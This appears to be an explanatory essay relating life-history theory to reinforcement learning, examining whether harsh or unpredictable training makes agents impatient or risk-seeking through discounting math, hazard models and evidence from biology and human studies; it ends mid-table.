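# Do harsh and unpredictable training environments make agents short-sighted and risk-seeking?

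## What life-history theory predicts and how it maps onto reinforcement learning

Life-history theory is the part of evolutionary biology that studies how natural selection divides an organism's effort among growth, survival and reproduction over its life. Biologists and psychologists often draw from it the prediction that organisms raised in harsh and unpredictable surroundings should take rewards early and run more risks. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Some agents also train in dangerous, poor or erratic environments, which raises the question of whether such training makes them short-sighted and risk-seeking too.

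The answer is not obvious. Before training starts, the designer normally decides how much delayed reward counts, so it is unclear what the environment can still change. "Harsh" and "unpredictable" each cover several conditions, some of which make an agent more patient or cautious. And taking the nearest reward is the right choice in an environment that may end at any moment, so an agent's doing so there is weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere.

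### The biological prediction

An organism has limited time and energy, so using more for one part of life leaves less for another. For example, an animal can breed young or first grow a larger, more durable body. Biologists call a life history fast if it involves early reproduction and many offspring, and slow if it involves late reproduction and few offspring. Psychologists also include high levels of risk taking and impulsivity in a fast life history, as Frankenhuis and Tiokhin note in *Bridging Evolutionary Biology and Developmental Psychology* (2018).

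Life-history theory predicts that the shorter the time an organism can expect to live and breed, the more it gains by maturing early, even if doing so harms its body. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Nettle (2016), in *Cognition in harsh and unpredictable environments*, extend this to human psychology. Where threats arrive without warning and opportunities vanish quickly, they expect people to be vigilant, to react with little deliberation and to discount the future steeply, because people there are less likely to receive later rewards. They call these responses adaptive in the sense that they aid reproductive success, which can be true even if they harm health.

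The standard definitions of harshness and unpredictability come from a 2009 paper by Bruce Ellis and three co-authors, which named both as basic environmental influences on life histories. Harshness is the rate of death and disability, at each age, from causes the individual cannot control, such as infectious disease. Unpredictability is random variation in harshness over space and time. The lack of control matters because, if care could lower the death rate, effort spent on staying alive would be worthwhile and the argument for a fast life would weaken.

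These definitions still leave a lot open. The 2016 review separates a wide spread of outcomes around a given average from a shift in the average itself. In *Theory and measurement of environmental unpredictability*, Young, Frankenhuis and Ellis (2020) concede that existing definitions are too loose to express in statistical terms. Frankenhuis and Tiokhin point to models in which scarce resources and high mortality, both of them "harsh", favour opposite life histories. Fenneman and Frankenhuis (2020) needed two notions of harshness and three of unpredictability for their formal model in *Is impulsive behavior adaptive in harsh and unpredictable environments?*, and the answer depended on which ones they used. They also defined impulsivity as acting without first gathering information about the consequences, which is different from preferring a small reward now to a larger one later.

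### Reinforcement learning in outline

Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto (2019), in *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, set out to connect the two fields. Their running example is a small bird that has to find enough food each day to survive the non-breeding season. The bird's energy reserve is the state, and its choice of where to forage is the action. The richest places also draw the most predators. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function assigns a number to each outcome, here whether the bird survived the day. A policy specifies an action for every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total of future reward.

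Behavioural ecologists usually compute that policy backwards from the last day of the season, which requires them to know all the probabilities. A reinforcement-learning agent instead acts through many episodes and adjusts its policy according to what followed its actions. Each episode runs from a starting state to an end, such as the bird's death or the close of the season.

Ecology and reinforcement learning use the words "agent" and "environment" differently. For an ecologist, a bird is the agent and its habitat is the environment. In reinforcement learning, the agent is only the part of the bird that learns and chooses, and the environment includes the rest of its body. A "harsh environment" for an artificial agent can therefore mean an empty energy store or a barren landscape.

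What the agent maximises is usually the discounted return. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for each step of delay. With γ near 0 the agent is short-sighted; with γ near 1 distant rewards count almost in full. A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead at which reward still matters, at 1/(1 − γ): 10 steps for a γ of 0.9, 100 steps for 0.99.

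In life-history theory, the discount rate follows from mortality and population growth, whereas in reinforcement learning somebody picks it (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026, *Why wait?*). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), discounting keeps infinite sums of reward finite and makes the learning procedure converge, so practitioners often treat γ as a tuning parameter rather than a claim about preferences. A thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), notes that agents built on deep neural networks also train more stably with a lower γ, even on tasks whose objective has no discounting.

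Some designers set γ with a formula. *XQCfD* (2026), a paper on faster training methods, makes the effective horizon a fifth of the episode length and keeps γ between 0.95 and 0.995. A 500-step task gets a γ of 0.99, and a 100-step task gets 0.95. Under a rule like this, an agent with short episodes has a short horizon before training begins.

"Learned discounting" therefore has to mean effective discounting, which is how steeply an agent's choices devalue delayed reward, whatever the cause. The designer sets γ, and training doesn't normally change it. A test environment in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) shows how to infer effective discounting from an agent's choices. A corridor holds a near reward of 0.5 and a far reward of 1.0. The agent should prefer the far reward if γ is above about 0.89 and the near one if it is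 below, which is consistent with the far reward being about six steps beyond the near one. If an agent with a γ of 0.99 reliably takes the near reward, its effective discount factor is below 0.89 and something other than γ is responsible.

Prasad made agents impulsive by lowering γ directly, so they are not an example of learned discounting. At the two lowest γ settings, the agents took the near reward in 100% and 94% of choices. But the untreated baseline also took it in 46%, so imperfect learning can probably look like impatience, and a single choice rate is weak evidence of impatience.

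An agent is risk-seeking if it prefers a gamble to a sure payment equal to the gamble's average, and risk-averse if it prefers the sure payment. For example, a coin flip between 0 and 10 points has an average of 5. An agent that values the flip as much as a sure 4 points has a certainty equivalent of 4 and is risk-averse. Writers on life history often use "risk" to mean danger of injury or death. Choosing a dangerous act need not be risk-seeking in the first sense, since even a risk-averse agent might choose it if every alternative ended in starvation. The standard training objective is expected discounted return, so an agent that maximises it perfectly is neutral towards gambles in discounted return, and any preference for or against such gambles needs an explanation.

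### Six conditions inside two words

For agents, harshness means frequent termination, low reward or large penalties for mistakes, and unpredictability means noise, volatility or uncertainty about the risk of termination. The examples below use two standard toy settings: a gridworld, where the agent moves from square to square, and a bandit, where it repeatedly chooses between slot machines. The corridor and the lava path are adapted from Prasad's environments.

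| Condition | Meaning | Small example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent termination | A high hazard, the probability per step that the episode ends and all later reward is lost | A corridor with 0.5 points nearby and 1 point six steps further on; the floor gives way with probability 15% at each step |
| Low reward | Little to gain, whatever the agent does | Two slot machines that pay out 5% and 55% of the time, where a rich world would have 45% and 95% |
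| Costly mistakes | Large losses from a wrong move, after which the episode continues | 1 point at the end of a path beside lava, 0.15 points across open floor; a slip into the lava costs 10 points |
| Noise | Random variation of outcomes around a fixed average | One machine always pays 1; the other pays 0 or 2 with equal chance |
| Volatility | How quickly the averages themselves change | Two machines that pay out 25% and 75% of the time and swap every 20 plays |
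| Uncertain hazard | A termination risk the agent does not know | The same corridor, with a hazard of 2% in half the episodes and 22% in the rest, and no sign of which |

The payout rates come from *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2024), a simulation study that compared poor, medium and rich bandits in stable and volatile versions. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (2025) also treats noise and volatility as separate settings, which it calls reward reliability and environmental stability.

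The examples show why one answer for all six is unlikely. In the corridor with a 15% hazard, the chance of surviving the six extra steps is about 0.38. The far point is then worth 0.38 on average, less than the 0.5 nearby, so even an agent with no discounting should take the near reward, because a high hazard has the same effect as a low discount factor.

The poor slot machines give an agent no such reason to hurry. The gap between the better and the worse machine is 50 percentage points in both the poor and the rich world, so the right choice is the same. More generally, dividing every reward by ten does not change the ranking of policies. Scarcity changes what an ideal agent should do only if it comes with something else, such as a stock of resources that can run out.

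Large penalties for mistakes make an agent more cautious. Suppose the agent slips once in every ten trips along the lava. The path then yields 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0 points on average, so the open floor, which yields 0.15 points, is the better choice. An observer would see the agent give up a large prize to stay safe, which is the opposite of the risk-seeking that the title question suggests.

Noise alone gives an ideal agent no reason to prefer either machine, since both average 1. Any steady preference must come from how the agent learns, or from something outside the bandit that makes the spread of outcomes matter. Volatility mostly affects how much the agent should rely on old experience, which misleads after a swap. In a volatile world, a surprising result may be the first sign of a change, whereas in a merely noisy one the agent should average it with earlier results.

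Uncertainty about the hazard can make waiting the better policy, even when the average hazard stays the same. With a known hazard of 12% per step, the chance of surviving six steps is about 0.46, and the near reward is the better choice. If the hazard in each episode is instead equally likely to be 2% or 22%, the average chance of survival rises to about 0.56, and the far reward is the better choice. This happens because the chance of survival rises more in the safe episodes than it falls in the dangerous ones.

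### Three claims in one question

"Harsh training makes agents short-sighted and risk-seeking" can mean that the agent behaves this way in the harsh environment, that it continues to do so in a benign one, or that training has changed what it values. People easily confuse these claims, and each needs quite different evidence.

The easiest effect to show is a change in behaviour inside the training environment, which requires training agents under harsh and mild conditions and measuring what they do there. *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (Hu, 2026) makes this comparison by simulating childhood adversity for agents that meet threats, prey and possible allies. Threat intensity, on a scale of 100, was 20 to 40 in the mild condition and 80 to 100 in the severe one. Among agents whose reward depended on dominance and defence, refusal to act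 because every option looked bad rose from zero to an average of 15%, while outward-directed behaviour, including aggression, fell from about 78% to 57%. Severe threat therefore made these agents more passive and hardly bolder. Agents rewarded for benefiting others showed no such refusal in any condition. But Hu measured behaviour in the same runs in which the agents learned, so the results don't show whether the agents were responding sensibly to bad conditions or had acquired a lasting disposition.

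Carry-over is a tendency that persists where it no longer helps, so an experimenter has to move the agents to a different environment to show it. In a clean design, the experimenter stops further learning, puts harsh-trained and mild-trained agents into the same benign environment, and compares their choices. The two groups should be equally competent, or low skill will be mistaken for impatience. The agents should also have some way to notice that conditions have changed, or the test will measure the effect of missing information instead of carry-over.

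Prasad comes closer to this. The study induced seven disorder-like patterns, six of them by altering rewards, and then removed the alteration. Compulsive checking and addiction-like behaviour faded, but agents that had learned to avoid a tile that gave a shock kept avoiding it, and recovered only under a curriculum of graded exposure. This is probably because an agent that never steps on the tile gets no evidence that the shock has gone.

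That explanation also means that carry-over doesn't require a change in values. The avoiding agent may value the same things as before but have an outdated estimate. Impatience is ambiguous in the same way. An agent that takes the near reward may discount heavily, or it may expect the later reward to be small or unlikely. In Tannira and Bettencourt's framework, an agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate, so slower expected growth and steeper discounting can lead to the same behavior.

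To show that an agent's values had changed, an experiment would have to rule out false beliefs and habits. The experimenter could vary the hazard and the size of the delayed reward separately, and check that the agent forecasts both correctly in the new environment. If the agent still took the near reward, even in unfamiliar layouts that called for different movements, neither a false belief nor a habit would explain the choice. For simple agents, the claim that values changed may not even make sense, because the reward function and γ are set in the training code and training changes only the policy and its estimates. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Nettle raise a similar question about people, asking whether self-control becomes fixed during development or keeps adjusting to circumstances.

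### Where the analogy is strained

Natural selection and neural network training are more alike than they first appear. Selection works on populations over generations, while training usually changes a single network by gradient updates, small adjustments to its weights in whatever direction improves the objective. But *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that evolutionary theory also has gradient-like equations. Lande's equation, for example, describes average traits under selection as climbing the slope of log mean fitness.

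Comparing what each process starts from is more useful. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) describes gradient descent as selection from one initial pool of random weight patterns, with no way to generate new variation on what it has already built. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) notes that selection has shaped a brain before it starts learning, while many networks start from random weights.

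The biological argument has two levels. Selection over many generations builds a response to hardship, and a harsh childhood then triggers it. Young and colleagues distinguish two ways this might happen. People may inherit a sensitivity to cues, such as the loss of a parent, that signalled unpredictable conditions through evolutionary history, or they may estimate unpredictability from their own experience, for example from how often their expectations turn out to be wrong. An agent trained from scratch can only learn from its own experience. It has no inherited reason to treat a bad start as a sign of later conditions, so if it becomes impatient, that is because impatience led to more reward, or seemed to, in the episodes it went through.

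Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto distinguish innate instructions that a cue switches on from behaviour that an organism acquires by trial and error. Ordinary reinforcement learning belongs with trial and error. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent across many tasks, which gives it its own way of learning within each one. It therefore has both levels and is the closer analogue of an evolved animal growing up.

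Termination is also a poor analogue of death. An animal can't learn from its own death, whereas the same network can learn from thousands of terminated episodes. Most agents don't grow or reproduce either, so the trade-offs that define a life history are largely missing unless a designer builds them in.

The remaining gap is between reproduction and reward. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto argue that selection shaped animals' reward systems to provide, within a lifetime, a proxy for reproductive success that comes much later. A designer sets an artificial agent's reward, which is not guaranteed to be a proxy for anything. Another difference is that fitness is often best measured as a lineage's long-term growth rate, which depends on the product of reproductive success across generations, whereas a return is a sum of rewards.

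Variation that affects a whole lineage at once can select for caution in animals, but the same variation in reward gives an agent that maximises expected return no reason to be cautious. A lineage that doubles in good years and shrinks to 40% of its size in bad ones, with the two equally common, has an average yearly growth factor of 1.2. Yet a good year and a bad year together leave it at 80% of its starting size, so it eventually dies out, and a lineage that stays the same size outlasts it. An agent that maximises expected return should choose an equal chance of a reward of 2 or 0.4 over a certain reward of 1, because the gamble's expected reward is 1.2.

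## Whether the prediction holds for animals and people

The claim that hardship makes organisms impatient and risk-seeking has weaker support in biology and psychology than its popularity suggests. Mathematical biologists disagree about when a higher death rate favours early reproduction, and models of impulsive choice predict opposite effects for different kinds of hardship. Disadvantaged people tend to be slightly more impatient, but the findings on risk taking are mixed.

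### When it pays to wait

Tannira and Bettencourt reduce every choice between sooner and later to a comparison of two rates. The present value of a reward collected at time t is

V(t) = R(t) × G(t)

where R is the size of the reward, which usually grows with waiting, and G is the discount function, which starts at 1 and falls. V rises as long as the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, which is the rate at which G falls, so the best time to collect is when the two are equal. Take a reward that starts at zero and grows by the same amount every year. Its growth rate is 1/t, which is 20% in year 5 and 5% in year 20. With a discount rate of 5% a year, the best time to collect is after 20 years. With a discount rate of 10%, it is after 10.

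For an animal deciding when to start breeding, the reward is fertility. Suppose that an animal that matures at age T goes on to produce m(T) offspring a year, and that m rises with T because a later start allows a larger body. Let μ be the death rate and r the growth rate of the population. Deaths discount late offspring because the parent may not live to have them. Population growth discounts them too, because an offspring born into a larger population is a smaller share of it. Adding up discounted offspring over a lifetime gives a version of the Euler–Lotka equation, which links births and deaths to population growth:

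1 = m(T) × e^(−(r + μ)T) / (r + μ)

The exponential covers the years before maturity, and the division by r + μ sums the breeding years after it. Selection favours the T with the highest r. At that r, no other T can make the right-hand side larger than 1, since a variant that did so would grow faster. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives the condition for the best age at maturity:

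m′(T) / m(T) = r + μ

An animal should keep growing as long as another year of growth raises its fertility by a larger percentage than deaths and population growth take away.

Now let juveniles die at rate μ_J and adults at rate μ_A. The exponential then contains μ_J and the divisor contains μ_A, and the condition becomes m′/m = r + μ_J. Adult mortality is absent from the condition because it shortens the breeding life by the same proportion whether the animal starts at two or at five. Each extra year of waiting, however, is another year in which a juvenile may die before breeding, so μ_J remains. A habitat that is dangerous only for adults therefore does not directly favor earlier maturity. If the adult deaths also slow population growth, r falls and the best age at maturity is later.

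### Why more deaths need not mean faster lives

Tannira and Bettencourt conclude that higher mortality moves reproduction to younger ages. This follows from their condition if mortality, μ, rises while the population growth rate, r, stays the same, but r depends on deaths. *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* (Dańko, Burger and colleagues, 2018) explains that when nothing limits a population's growth, adding the same death rate at every age lowers r by exactly that amount. The sum r + μ therefore stays the same, and so does the best age at maturity. A parent is less likely to live long enough to have a late offspring, but slower population growth reduces the disadvantage of being born late by enough to cancel this effect.

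This result has long been disputed. In 1957 the biologist George Williams predicted that higher adult death rates would select for faster ageing, and many writers have extended the idea to early reproduction. In *Evolutionary Ecology of Senescence and a Reassessment of Williams' 'Extrinsic Mortality' Hypothesis*, Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown (2019) argue that formal theory shows his verbal model is wrong. In *Does extrinsic mortality accelerate the pace of life?*, André and Rousset (2020) find that a high death rate can speed up life histories, but they reject the usual explanation that it leaves little time to reproduce. They attribute the effect to changes in how much individuals compete as the population becomes denser.

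Researchers who think mortality does matter start from the fact that no population grows forever. Food or nest sites run out, and crowding then limits births or survival. Dańko and colleagues argue that the growth rate, r, is therefore the wrong measure of success for most species. Where crowding reduces births or kills the young, selection favours the highest expected number of offspring over a lifetime. That measure doesn't include the growth rate, so a fall in growth can't offset the effect of extra deaths.

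A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an animal that matures at age T produces 0.0272 × T offspring a year without crowding, and the death rate from predators rises from 6% to 8% a year at all ages.

| Effect of crowding | What the extra deaths change | Best age at maturity before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, so the population keeps growing | Population growth falls from 4% to 2% a year | 10 and 10 years |
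| More deaths, equally at all ages | Deaths from crowding fall from 4% to 2% a year | 10 and 10 years |
| Fewer births | Crowding suppresses 36% of births instead of 64% | 16.7 and 12.5 years |

If crowding kills animals of all ages, each death from predation reduces crowding and so prevents other deaths, and total mortality returns to its previous level. If crowding instead reduces births, predation lets the survivors have more offspring. This helps early and late breeders in the same proportion, so the higher death rate has its full effect on when animals breed.

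Other forms of crowding reverse the prediction. Dańko, Burger and Kozłowski (2017), in *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories*, modelled animals that divide their energy between growth, reproduction and bodily repair, and looked for the strategy that no rival could displace. When crowding made it harder for all animals to gain energy, higher mortality delayed maturity because the survivors had more food and gained more by growing. Higher mortality also delayed maturity when crowding mostly killed older animals. That case may help explain why guppies from streams with many predators lived much longer than guppies from safer streams, a well-known exception to Williams' prediction. The model reproduces the direction of this result, but its effect on ageing is small.

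So the disagreement is partly about which kind of crowding is common. Dańko and colleagues think that crowding mostly affects births and the young, so the popular prediction would be right for many species, but they concede that ecologists rarely know its exact form in the wild. In *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023) compared ten ways in which crowding might limit a population. They found, similarly, that higher mortality favours fast lives if crowding harms the young and slow lives if it harms the survival of older animals. They suggest that a pattern like the one Williams predicted may be indirect evidence that crowding harms the young. That is reasonable, but the same pattern can't also be an independent test of Williams' prediction.

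Reinforcement learning normally lacks the compensation that complicates the prediction for animals. When a designer raises the hazard, γ stays the same and nothing offsets the shorter expected episode. The case for a short horizon under frequent termination may therefore be simpler for agents than for animals, but it has to rest on calculations for agents, because biology gives it no general support.

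### Which kinds of hardship favour impulsive choice

Age at first breeding is very different from a choice between two sums of money, so models of impulsive choice are closer to the question. Most of them deal with either information impulsivity, which is acting uninformed, or temporal impulsivity, which is preferring sooner rewards. Van Baal, Hohwy and colleagues (2023), in *Fenneman, Frankenhuis, and Todd's (2022) review of formal impulsivity models*, illustrate the difference with job seekers. One who doesn't look into the alternatives is informationally impulsive, and one who takes the job on offer when a better one will soon come up is temporally impulsive. A person can show one kind without the other, for example by consulting several financial advisers before deciding to spend their retirement savings now.

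Fenneman and Frankenhuis modelled information impulsivity, which means acting without first gathering information. Harshness in their model meant either poor resources on average or frequent harm from outside, such as random attacks. Unpredictability meant variation in the resources, variation in the harm, or the chance of interruption, where a resource disappears while the animal is still examining it. Acting without information could be the better choice when resources were mostly bad or mostly good, and was less likely to be when they were middling. This makes sense if information is only worth gathering when it might change the decision. A high chance of interruption also favoured acting at once. Harm from outside made little difference, although most people mean danger when they call an environment harsh.

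*In which environments is impulsive behavior adaptive?* (Fenneman, Frankenhuis and Todd, 2022) reviews 30 models from psychology, biology, economics and management, covering both kinds of impulsivity. The table combines its results with those of the 2020 model.

| Meaning of the condition | Does it favour impulsive choice? |
| --- | --- |
| Harshness as closeness to a critical threshold, such as bankruptcy | Yes, for both kinds |
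| Harshness as scarce resources | Sometimes, depending on the type and degree of scarcity |
| Harshness as frequent harm from outside | Hardly, for information impulsivity |
| Unpredictability as frequent interruption | Yes, for both kinds |
| Unpredictability as variable resources | No; predictable resources favour both kinds |
| Unpredictability as change over time | Information impulsivity pays if change is absent or very frequent, but not in between; temporal impulsivity pays if change is absent |

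The standard argument works for interruptions and for individuals close to ruin, but fails for variable resources, where the models predict the opposite. In training environments, frequent termination is the nearest equivalent of interruption, so the models support the prediction there. Noisy rewards are closer to variable resources, so this literature gives no reason to expect that adding noise will make an agent more impulsive. However, these results describe ideal behaviour and don't show that any animal, person or program learns it.

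### What studies of people have found

Psychologists usually look for the effects of a harsh childhood on later behaviour, which assumes that childhood contains useful information about adulthood. Frankenhuis and Tiokhin argue that even moderate unpredictability makes early life a poor guide to later conditions, particularly for long-lived animals such as humans. In the models they discuss, adapting development to an expected level of harshness is beneficial only if the environment is predictable. This makes it awkward to group harshness with unpredictability, because the less predictable the world is, the less reason a child has to base an adult strategy on early hardship.

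The best summary of the evidence on impatience is *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of environmental disadvantage* (Felton, Kahn and colleagues, 2025). It covers 28 articles on 20 separate samples of people under 18 who chose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later. Across the 11 studies that measured family income or something close to it, the pooled correlation between income and steep discounting was −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to −0.08. Young people from poorer families tended to be more impatient, and the studies agreed closely, but income accounted for only about 1% of the variation between individuals. The true figure may be even smaller, because the results were lopsided in a way that suggests some studies are missing. Parental education had the same pooled correlation in four studies, but it was not statistically significant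 and changed a lot when Felton and colleagues left out single studies.

There was almost no variation between the income studies for any moderator to explain. The larger differences were between kinds of disadvantage:

- Children of parents with a substance use disorder discounted more steeply than other children, by about a third of a standard deviation (four studies).
- Harsh parenting and neglect had correlations with steep discounting of about 0.18 to 0.26, from two samples.
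- A chaotic household had a correlation of 0.27 with discounting a year later, but an earlier wave of the same sample showed no significant relation.
- Stressful life events had correlations of 0.06 or less, neither of them significant, in the one study that measured them.

The links with parental problems also appeared more reliably in clinical samples than in ordinary ones. Felton and colleagues infer that instability close to the child matters more than a shortage of money. But the data don't clearly separate harshness from unpredictability, since a parent who hits a child every week is harsh but quite predictable. Stressful events, arguably the most direct measure of unpredictability on the list, showed almost no link.

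None of these correlations shows that hardship causes impatience. Parents pass on genes as well as surroundings, and the studies did not control for this. The concern is greatest for parents with substance use disorder, because adults with the disorder tend to discount steeply and their children may inherit that tendency. Impatience may also lead to hardship. In one sample, young people who discounted steeply later had more stressful events of the kind people help to cause. Most of the children from poor families were presumably still poor when researchers tested them. A teenager who takes $15 today over $35 in two weeks may need the money now, or may doubt that the $35 will come. The choice could be a sensible response to present conditions, as it could be for an agent tested in the environment where it was trained.

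Studies that ask adults about their childhood come a little closer to testing for carry-over. In *Harshness and unpredictability during childhood* (Guzmán-Lavín, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025), 368 adults in Chile answered questionnaires about childhood poverty and family instability, then played a game that measures risk taking. Players inflate a balloon on a screen, and each pump adds five pesos to a temporary pot. The balloon bursts at a random point between the 1st and the 128th pump, and players lose the pot if they haven't already banked it.

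Neither harshness nor unpredictability in childhood predicted how much risk people took. Each standard deviation of harshness went with 0.02 standard deviations more risk taking, and each standard deviation of unpredictability with 0.05 less, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. Current neighbourhood poverty, family support and being in a relationship made no difference in the full sample. The only interaction found contradicted the prediction. Harshness went with more risk taking among women who had first had sex relatively late, whereas the theory links risk taking with early sexual activity. The sample was large enough to detect a small-to-medium effect, but probably not one as weak as the correlation between income and impatience.

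The game also doesn't measure risk-seeking in the strict sense. With these odds, a player earns the most on average by stopping at 64 pumps, but participants averaged about 40 on balloons that didn't burst. Typical players therefore took less risk than would have maximised their winnings, and someone who pumped 50 times was just less cautious than they were. Players didn't know the odds, though, and may have stopped early for that reason.

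Earlier findings also conflict. Guzmán-Lavín and colleagues cite experiments in which people from poor homes took more risks after reminders of death, a replication that did not find this kind of interaction, and a study in which people raised in deprivation were risk-averse.

### Mortality is too low to explain human impatience

Even if poor people are more impatient, the risk of death can't be the main reason. Mell, Baumard and André (2019), in *Time is money*, cite data from 53 countries in which people discounted rewards by 46% over one year, while their average risk of dying within the year was 0.148%. They valued $100 a year away at about $54, when mortality alone would justify $99.85. Mell and colleagues say mortality explains 0.13% of the discounting, but their two figures imply about 0.3%. Even if people died at ten times the rate, it would explain only about 3%. Tannira and Bettencourt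 describe a smaller gap for humans and animals generally, with discount rates predicted from mortality 10 to 100 times lower than the measured ones.

People can lose a delayed reward because they die first or because the person who promised it doesn't pay. Mell and colleagues accept that such risks may contribute to short-sightedness, but propose an explanation that applies even when payment is certain. Someone who receives resources now can invest them, for example by growing, repairing a shelter or buying a car to get to work. Someone who waits loses what these investments would have produced in the meantime, which Mell and colleagues call a waiting cost.

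In their model, an individual puts everything into growth until maturity and everything into reproduction afterwards. "Growth" means any increase in capital, which includes the body, skills and possessions, and each extra unit of capital brings a smaller return than the one before. If mortality is constant, the best discount rate during growth equals the return on one more unit of capital. Mortality does not affect this rate, because an individual who dies before reproducing leaves no offspring however much capital it has. When the return falls to the death rate, growth stops, and from then on the discount rate depends only on the death rate.

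Two kinds of poverty then have opposite effects. Individuals who start with little capital should be impatient, because each addition to it makes a large difference. But individuals in a place where investment achieves little should start out more patient, because they lose little by waiting. Poor people discount the future steeply, and Mell and colleagues infer from this that deprivation usually means starting with little capital. That is plausible, but the observed impatience can't also count as a test, because it was used to decide which kind of poverty people face.

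The size of the effect is also uncertain. An extra unit of resources would have to return about 60% a year to produce discounting of 46% a year without any risk of losing the reward. That return is more plausible for someone who needs a deposit to get off the street than for an average person across 53 countries. In the model, adults who have stopped growing discount only at their death rate, so the model can explain adult impatience only to the extent that adults are still building up capital.

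When individuals lose something by waiting, impatience also need not come with risk-seeking. With diminishing returns, losing a unit of capital hurts more than gaining one helps, so the model predicts that individuals who start with little will be both more impatient and more risk-averse. A survival threshold can change this, since someone about to fall below it may have nothing to lose by gambling. Away from such thresholds, Tannira and Bettencourt similarly find that impatience goes with risk aversion. If a reward grows at an average rate g with random fluctuations of size σ, an individual with risk aversion η should treat it as growing at only g − ησ²/2. With average growth of 5% a year, fluctuations of 20% and a risk aversion of 2, the effective growth rate is 1%. An individual with a discount rate of 3% would then take the reward at once, whereas a risk-neutral individual (η = 0) with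 the same discount rate would keep waiting.

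## How the risk of early termination shortens an agent's horizon

For an agent, unlike an animal population, nothing offsets a higher risk of termination. Simple algebra shows that if the agent's actions can't change this risk, raising it has exactly the same effect on the best policy as lowering the discount factor. The effect is different when the agent can reduce the risk or doesn't know how high it is.

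### Why a hazard multiplies the discount factor

Suppose that after every step the episode continues with probability s, whatever the agent does, so the hazard is 1 − s. The agent collects a reward r that is due in t steps only if the episode survives all t of them, which has probability s^t. The training objective also multiplies the reward by γ^t. Its expected contribution is therefore

γ^t × s^t × r = (γs)^t × r

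The same holds for every reward in the episode, so every policy has the same expected return as it would with discount factor γs in a world without hazard. Policies therefore rank in the same order in both problems.

If an agent has a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 0.95 probability of surviving each step, its effective discount factor is the product, 0.9405, and its effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 17. Without the risk of termination, a reward of 10 due in 20 steps is worth 8.2 now, so the agent should wait for it rather than take an immediate 4. The risk lowers that value to 2.9, so the agent should take the 4.

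When the discount factor γ and the per-step survival probability s are both close to 1, 1 − γs is approximately (1 − γ) + (1 − s). The larger of these two terms therefore mostly determines the agent's horizon, so a risk of termination matters most to agents that would otherwise be patient.

| γ | Effective horizon without hazard | With a hazard of 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.9 steps |
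| 0.99 | 100 steps | 16.8 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 19.6 steps |

With a hazard of 5%, no choice of γ can raise the horizon above 20 steps.

An agent can learn to discount for the risk of termination without any concept of danger. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state as the next reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, and they count the value after termination as zero. If the next state is worth 10 and one episode in twenty ends before reaching it, its value averages 9.5 before it is multiplied by γ. The agent therefore acts as if it discounted future rewards more steeply, even though γ stays at 0.99 in the training code.

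Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, trace the equivalence between termination risk and discounting to a book from 1970 and stress that it holds only in expectation. With no other discounting, a 5% chance of termination at each step turns a reward of 10 in 20 steps into a 36% chance of 10 and a 64% chance of nothing. Discounting at 0.95 per step, with no risk of termination, turns it into a certain 3.6. An agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between the two, but a risk-averse agent prefers the certain 3.6. The two also produce different training data, since with termination risk almost two thirds of episodes end before the agent sees what happens at step 20.

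### Environments that start over

Termination can shorten the horizon even if the agent keeps earning rewards afterwards. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) models two foragers on a line of sites with a small known reward at one end and a larger, undiscovered one at the other. Each forager has a fixed exploration rate (how often it moves at random), and the two split any reward they collect at the same site. In an extension of the model, the patch runs out with probability κ at each step. Both foragers then start at the small reward in a new patch, with no memory of the large one.

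Wolfe and Plotkin proved that the foragers face the same game as in a permanent patch with γ reduced to γ(1 − κ). Up to the first reset, the expected payoff is that of a permanent patch with the lower discount factor, because each later step counts only if no reset has come first. After the reset, the foragers start the same game again, and it is worth what it was worth at the beginning. Writing V for the payoff with resets and π for the payoff in a permanent patch at the lower discount factor, this gives

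V = π + V × γκ / (1 − γ(1 − κ))

which rearranges to

V = π × (1 − γ(1 − κ)) / (1 − γ)

The factor multiplying π is the same for every exploration rate, so it can't affect which rate is best. With a γ of 0.999 and one reset per thousand steps on average, the factor is about 2 and the effective horizon falls from 1,000 steps to 500. With a shorter horizon, the distant reward must also be larger to be worth searching for, so frequent resets favour staying with the small reward.

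The horizon shortens because present choices stop mattering at the reset. Even an agent that will earn plenty in its next patch has no reason to invest in this one. The proof requires the reduced discount factor to be high enough that a forager that has found the large reward still prefers it from every site. The proof doesn't cover volatility in which the rewards change while the foragers keep their positions and what they have learned, a case Wolfe and Plotkin leave open.

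### Impatience and expected danger look the same

An observer who sees only an agent's choices can work out the product γs, but not γ or s separately. The three agents below all value 10 points received 20 steps from now at 2.9 points, so they all take 4 points now instead.

| γ | Hazard in training | Product | Value of the 10 points after the hazard is gone and the agent has relearned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
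| 0.99 | 5% | 0.9405 | 8.2 |
| 0.95 | 1% | 0.9405 | 3.6 |
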